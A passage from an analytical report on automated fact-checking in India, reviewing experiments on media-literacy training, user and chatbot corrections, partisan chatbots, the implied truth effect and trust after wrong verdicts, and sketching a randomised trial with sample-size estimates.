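Name swaps with supplied evidence cannot reveal bias in a live search, which may find better sources for one party than for another. To detect that bias, the auditor needs real claims and fact-checkers who judge them without seeing the tool's verdict. The operator should publish error rates for each party, counting missed falsehoods separately from wrongly flagged truths. If a tool wrongly flagged 10% of one party's true claims and 15% of another's, the auditor would need nearly 700 true claims from each party to have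 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HiFACTMix's developers described their annotation as politically neutral but published no error rates by party.

Operators should also publish how many people appeal against a label, how many appeals succeed and how long they take, with separate figures for each party and language. A well-organised party could file thousands of weak appeals, so the share that succeed is more informative than the total. Many people never appeal, especially if they don't know about the label or can't use the form in their language, so the auditor should also review a random sample of unchallenged labels. On Facebook, this sample would still miss politicians' own posts, because Meta exempts them from fact-checking.

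## Whether corrections change what Indians believe

Even an accurate fact-checking tool that treats every party equally could leave people believing the same rumours. Experiments in India have found mostly small effects from brief corrections and larger, longer-lasting ones from months of teaching. Few tested automated corrections, and none appears to have compared how supporters of different Indian parties respond to a chatbot's verdicts.

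### Two programmes in Bihar

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested media-literacy training in Gaya, Bihar, during the 2019 general election. Fieldworkers visited adults at home for up to an hour. They demonstrated a reverse image search and the Alt News website, then went through a flyer explaining why four political stories were false. One group got corrections of pro-BJP stories and another of anti-BJP stories. A control group learned about plastic pollution instead.

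About two weeks later, after people had voted but before the count, fieldworkers returned and asked them to judge 14 stories, 12 of which were false. On average, the trained groups did not do measurably better than the control group. They had understood the training at the time, since fewer than 5% of people gave a wrong answer about either of two stories that the fieldworker had just debunked.

The average hides a difference between BJP supporters and other people on the six false stories that favoured the party. Among non-supporters, trained people identified 0.277 more of these stories as false than untrained people did, a gain of nearly 5 percentage points. Trained BJP supporters identified 0.135 fewer than untrained supporters, a loss of about 2 points. Badrinathan attributes the loss to motivated reasoning, in which people defend what they already want to believe. BJP supporters may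 also have reacted against Alt News, which some of them consider biased. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because both trained groups saw the site.

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a much longer programme with teenagers. A state government agency offered it as a certified course in village libraries. The classes covered common biases, ways to check sources and images, and how to talk to relatives who share false claims. Pupils in control villages took conversational English classes.

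| | Home visits, 2019 | Classes, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 adults with smartphones | 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages |
| Teaching | One visit of up to an hour | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework |
| Topic | Party politics | Health |
| Stories in the first test | 12 false, 2 true | 4 false, 4 true |
| Average effect | None detected | 0.32 standard deviations |
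| Last follow-up | 2 weeks | About 4 months |

The table shows the programme's effect on discernment, the ability to tell true stories from false ones. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, here among pupils in the control group. The researchers estimate that the programme moved the median pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile of that group, at a cost of $4.84 per pupil.

When the team telephoned 2,059 of the pupils four months later, the gain in judging health stories was still 0.26 standard deviations. The gain for political stories from the 2024 election, which the classes had not covered, was 0.31. Parents of the pupils who took the course had also become better at judging health stories, by 0.27 standard deviations.

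Sample size does not explain why the home visits failed. With about 800 trained people and 400 controls, the 2019 trial would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. Amar and colleagues emphasise repetition, learning with classmates and a trusted setting. The pupils were also younger and learned about health outside an election campaign, so they probably had fewer party loyalties to defend. The programme combined all these features, and its teachers came from a different pool than the English teachers, so nobody can tell which feature mattered most.

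Other short interventions show the same pattern. Amar and colleagues cite a study in which written tips improved discernment by 0.11 standard deviations among urban, English-speaking Indians online, but had no effect when delivered face to face.

The classes provide only a weak check on the 2019 result for BJP supporters. Amar and colleagues found no consistent difference by party, but they could not ask households which party they supported because they were working with the government. Instead, they asked local leaders how each sub-caste tended to vote and assigned households a party on that basis. Mistakes in these assignments could hide a real difference, so the 2019 result still needs a direct replication.

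### Corrections from other users

In a private chat group, a correction usually has to come from another member. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024), in *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*, tested such corrections in an online experiment with about 5,100 Indians and found substantial effects. According to ThePrint, an early version of the study found that simply expressing doubt, as in the title, worked about as well as a correction based on a credible fact-check.

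Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, got weaker results with comments on Facebook posts. In March 2021 they showed 1,000 Indians nine real English-language posts about Covid-19, six of which were false. Under four of the false posts, some participants saw a short comment from another user saying the claim was untrue. For others, the comment also included a preview of a fact-check from an outlet such as the BBC or The Quint.

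Indians who saw no corrections rated their belief in the false posts at about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, so corrections had room to lower it. Comments without a link reduced belief by 0.08, or 5%, which could easily be chance. Comments with a link reduced it by 0.16, or 11%. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 and the difference between them was not significant, so these results do not show that the link doubled the effect.

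The two studies' results may differ partly because doubt from a member of one's own chat group carries more weight than a stranger's comment on Facebook. Both experiments guaranteed that a correction would appear, whereas members of the Jharkhand village's WhatsApp groups almost never corrected each other. Even the pupils in Bihar, who became less willing to share a friend's misinformation, became no more willing to correct the friend.

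Software could make corrections easier by drafting a polite reply for a group member to paste. But if unsupported doubt is as persuasive as evidence, doubt may work just as well against true messages as against false ones. A party could then ask volunteers to reply "I don't think that's true" to every accurate report about its government.

### Corrections from chatbots

The most relevant Indian evidence on automated corrections comes from Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. They tested a fact-checking chatbot in India, the United States and Singapore, with about 2,200 people in the main analysis, around 890 of them Indian. All the false items were genuine images with misleading captions. One paired a Singapore news photograph with a caption crediting the BJP with bringing the metro to India's cities.

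The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no correction, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot first asked the user whether the image matched the caption and the evidence, then moved on to the source and the surrounding facts, and gave its conclusion last.

Across the three countries, the chatbot improved discernment by 0.097 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Links and written explanations had no clear effect on discernment. All three kinds of correction made people less willing to share the false items, by about 0.12 standard deviations, although this effect appeared in India and Singapore but not in the United States. The sharing results are based on what people said they would do rather than on records of what they shared.

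A week later, without the chatbot, the gain had probably faded, but there is little sign that people ended up worse than if they had never used it. The chatbot had initially raised scores by about 0.07 on the five-point scale. The chatbot group then declined by 0.10 relative to the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.12. Jaidka and colleagues stress this decline, but the combined data fit the simpler explanation that the initial gain faded.

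The Indian data are more worrying but less consistent. When the researchers used each person's answer on the last false item of the first session as the baseline, the Indian chatbot group had fallen by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the control group at follow-up. When they used each person's average score instead, the Indian result was too uncertain to support a conclusion on its own. Because the finding depends so much on the choice of baseline, it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that chatbots damage people's judgement.

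In another experiment cited by Jaidka and colleagues, 894 participants in the United States and India received political information either from a chatbot or as a plain list. Those who used the chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but were worse at recognising misinformation.

AI can also deliver corrections that people wrote in advance. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) reports a field experiment with 434 low-literacy women in suburban India. A video with an AI-generated presenter who looked like a member of the viewer's community cut belief in health misinformation by 30%, nearly twice the reduction from a neutral presenter. The reduction lasted three weeks. The resemblance helped most with beliefs that the community reinforced, such as blaming women for infertility, and made almost no difference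 to gaps in medical knowledge. Similar presenters might also reduce belief in political rumours about a religious group, but a party could use them to spread such rumours.

### Chatbots with a political leaning

People might reject a correction from a chatbot that seems to support the other side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, but only with Americans. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-wing outlook, while the other used right-leaning sites and a right-wing outlook. Both also consulted professional fact-checks where possible.

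The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, while the 293 in the second chose one of the two. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
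| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference. In the first study, He and colleagues found that a true headline unwelcome to the participant's side gained less trust if the chatbot also seemed politically distant, but they found no such pattern for false headlines. When participants could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, much as Republicans on X favour Grok.

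Whether the verdict was correct mattered far more. Wrongly calling a true headline false reduced trust by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. By the first study's figures, a chatbot that was right about three-quarters of true headlines and called the rest false would raise average trust in them by 0.46, half as much as a perfect one. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not assign the mistakes at random, and the chatbots may have made them on headlines that people also found unusually hard to judge.

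An Indian version of the American study could give different results. BJP supporters in Badrinathan's study became less accurate after corrections, whereas the Americans mostly moved their ratings toward the verdict, whatever their politics. But this contrast may reflect the timing more than the country, because the Americans rated the same headline minutes after discussing it, while Badrinathan's participants in Gaya judged a set of stories two weeks after their training.

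Results can vary between countries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared Indian, British and American participants on beliefs and behaviour in public policy, finance and health. Indians differed significantly from the British or the Americans in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Some of this may reflect who took part in each country, but the differences are a good reason not to assume that American findings apply in India.

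### True news and unlabelled posts

Corrections can also change what people believe about uncorrected posts. Wack and Warren cite experiments outside India in which fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation made people doubt accurate news as well as false news. The classes in Bihar also made pupils slightly more sceptical of true health stories at first. Four months later, that effect was no longer detectable, but the pupils still rejected more false stories.

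Amar and colleagues consider a little extra scepticism acceptable where established news channels also broadcast falsehoods. Whether it is acceptable depends on the share of messages that are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are false, and a general warning lowers belief in each false message by 10 percentage points and in each true one by 2. An average reader would then believe 5 fewer false messages and 19 fewer true ones. Correcting a specific claim is less likely to reduce belief in true messages, provided the correction is right.

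In another experiment that Wack and Warren cite, warnings on some false headlines created the opposite problem by making the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. If fact-checkers label 10 of 100 false posts and belief in those falls by 20 percentage points, a reader believes 2 fewer falsehoods on average. But if belief in the other 90 rises by 3 points, the reader believes 2.7 more, a net increase of 0.7. The labels would also raise belief in unlabelled true posts, which is a benefit.

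Altay and colleagues tested whether correcting some posts changes belief in uncorrected ones. In Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, they found no significant change, whether the uncorrected posts were true or false. This is reassuring about corrections in users' comments, but an official-looking platform label may create a stronger expectation that someone has checked everything. Any such effect could matter most for politicians' own statements on Facebook, which Meta exempts from fact-checking.

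A tool that also confirms true claims could reduce both problems. Wack and Warren cite research showing that confirmations strengthened belief in accurate information, and a four-country experiment in which people were more willing to engage with confirmations than with refutations. A tipline would therefore need to confirm true claims as promptly as it refutes false ones.

### Trust after a wrong verdict

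He and colleagues measured how a wrong verdict changes trust in a headline, but not how users react when they discover the mistake. No Indian study appears to have measured that either. A parent might ask a fact-checking tool whether school lunches have stopped, get a confident "false", and then learn that they have. That parent may ignore the next verdict, even if it is correct and concerns something more dangerous, and may also lose trust in the journalists whose fact-check the tool cited. Someone who never discovers the mistake may trust the tool as much as before and keep repeating its answer.

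If an automated fact-checker's errors mostly concern one party's true claims, that party's supporters will discover more of the errors. Researchers who later survey these supporters might then mistake their justified distrust for partisan prejudice.

Cautious answers can also do harm. In the first American study, the answer "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63, though in the second it raised trust slightly. A tool that declines to judge a new report may therefore still make people doubt the report. Explaining that the tool has found no evidence yet, and sending an update when it does, might help, but someone would have to test whether users understand the difference.

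Researchers could measure how much a mistake damages trust in a fact-checking tool by having the tool give a randomly chosen group one wrong answer about something harmless, such as a cricket record, and then correct it the next day. They would then compare how much this group and a control group believed the tool's later, accurate answers about political claims. A third group could learn of the mistake from a friend instead of the tool, to test whether admitting an error protects trust.

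### A trial before deployment

An organisation that wants to send automated verdicts on WhatsApp should first run a randomised trial. One group would get the automated replies, a second would get fact-checks written by journalists and a third would get unrelated messages. Because the first two groups would both receive corrections, comparing them would show whether automated replies change beliefs less than journalists' fact-checks do.

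Participants should judge equal numbers of true and false claims, balanced between those that help and those that hurt the governing party. This would stop people from getting a high score by rejecting everything, as they could in Gaya. The organisers should leave some claims without a reply, to test for the implied truth effect. They should also measure belief and confidence separately, as *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured knowledge and confidence among American and Indian chatbot users.

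The messages should be in the forms people use, such as Hindi in Devanagari, Hinglish, Bengali and Tamil, and include images and voice notes. The trial could also vary who appears to send the correction. Armand, Augsburg and colleagues did this in *Social Proximity and Misinformation* (2023), using health messages in two Indian cities with Hindu-Muslim tensions to test whether it mattered if sender and recipient shared a religion.

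To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the chatbot's initial benefit, the trial would need about 1,570 people in each group. To get reliable results for each of four languages, it would need that many per group in every language. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects on BJP supporters and on everyone else would take nearly 6,300 people per group, four times as many as detecting the overall effect, even if half the sample supported the BJP.

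Replies may also reach the control group, since participants can forward them and knowledge can spread within families, as in Bihar. Assigning whole villages to the treatment or control group would limit this, but neighbours tend to give similar answers, so each extra person from the same village adds less information. With 20 people per village and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the sample would have to be almost twice as large.

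The trial's organisers should ask participants directly which party they support, though this may be impossible if a government runs the trial. They should retest participants after a week and again after a month, without the tool and with claims they have not seen. If the benefit disappears as quickly as it did in Jaidka and colleagues' study, the tool may still be worth running to correct individual rumours, but it would have to reach people each time a new one spreads.
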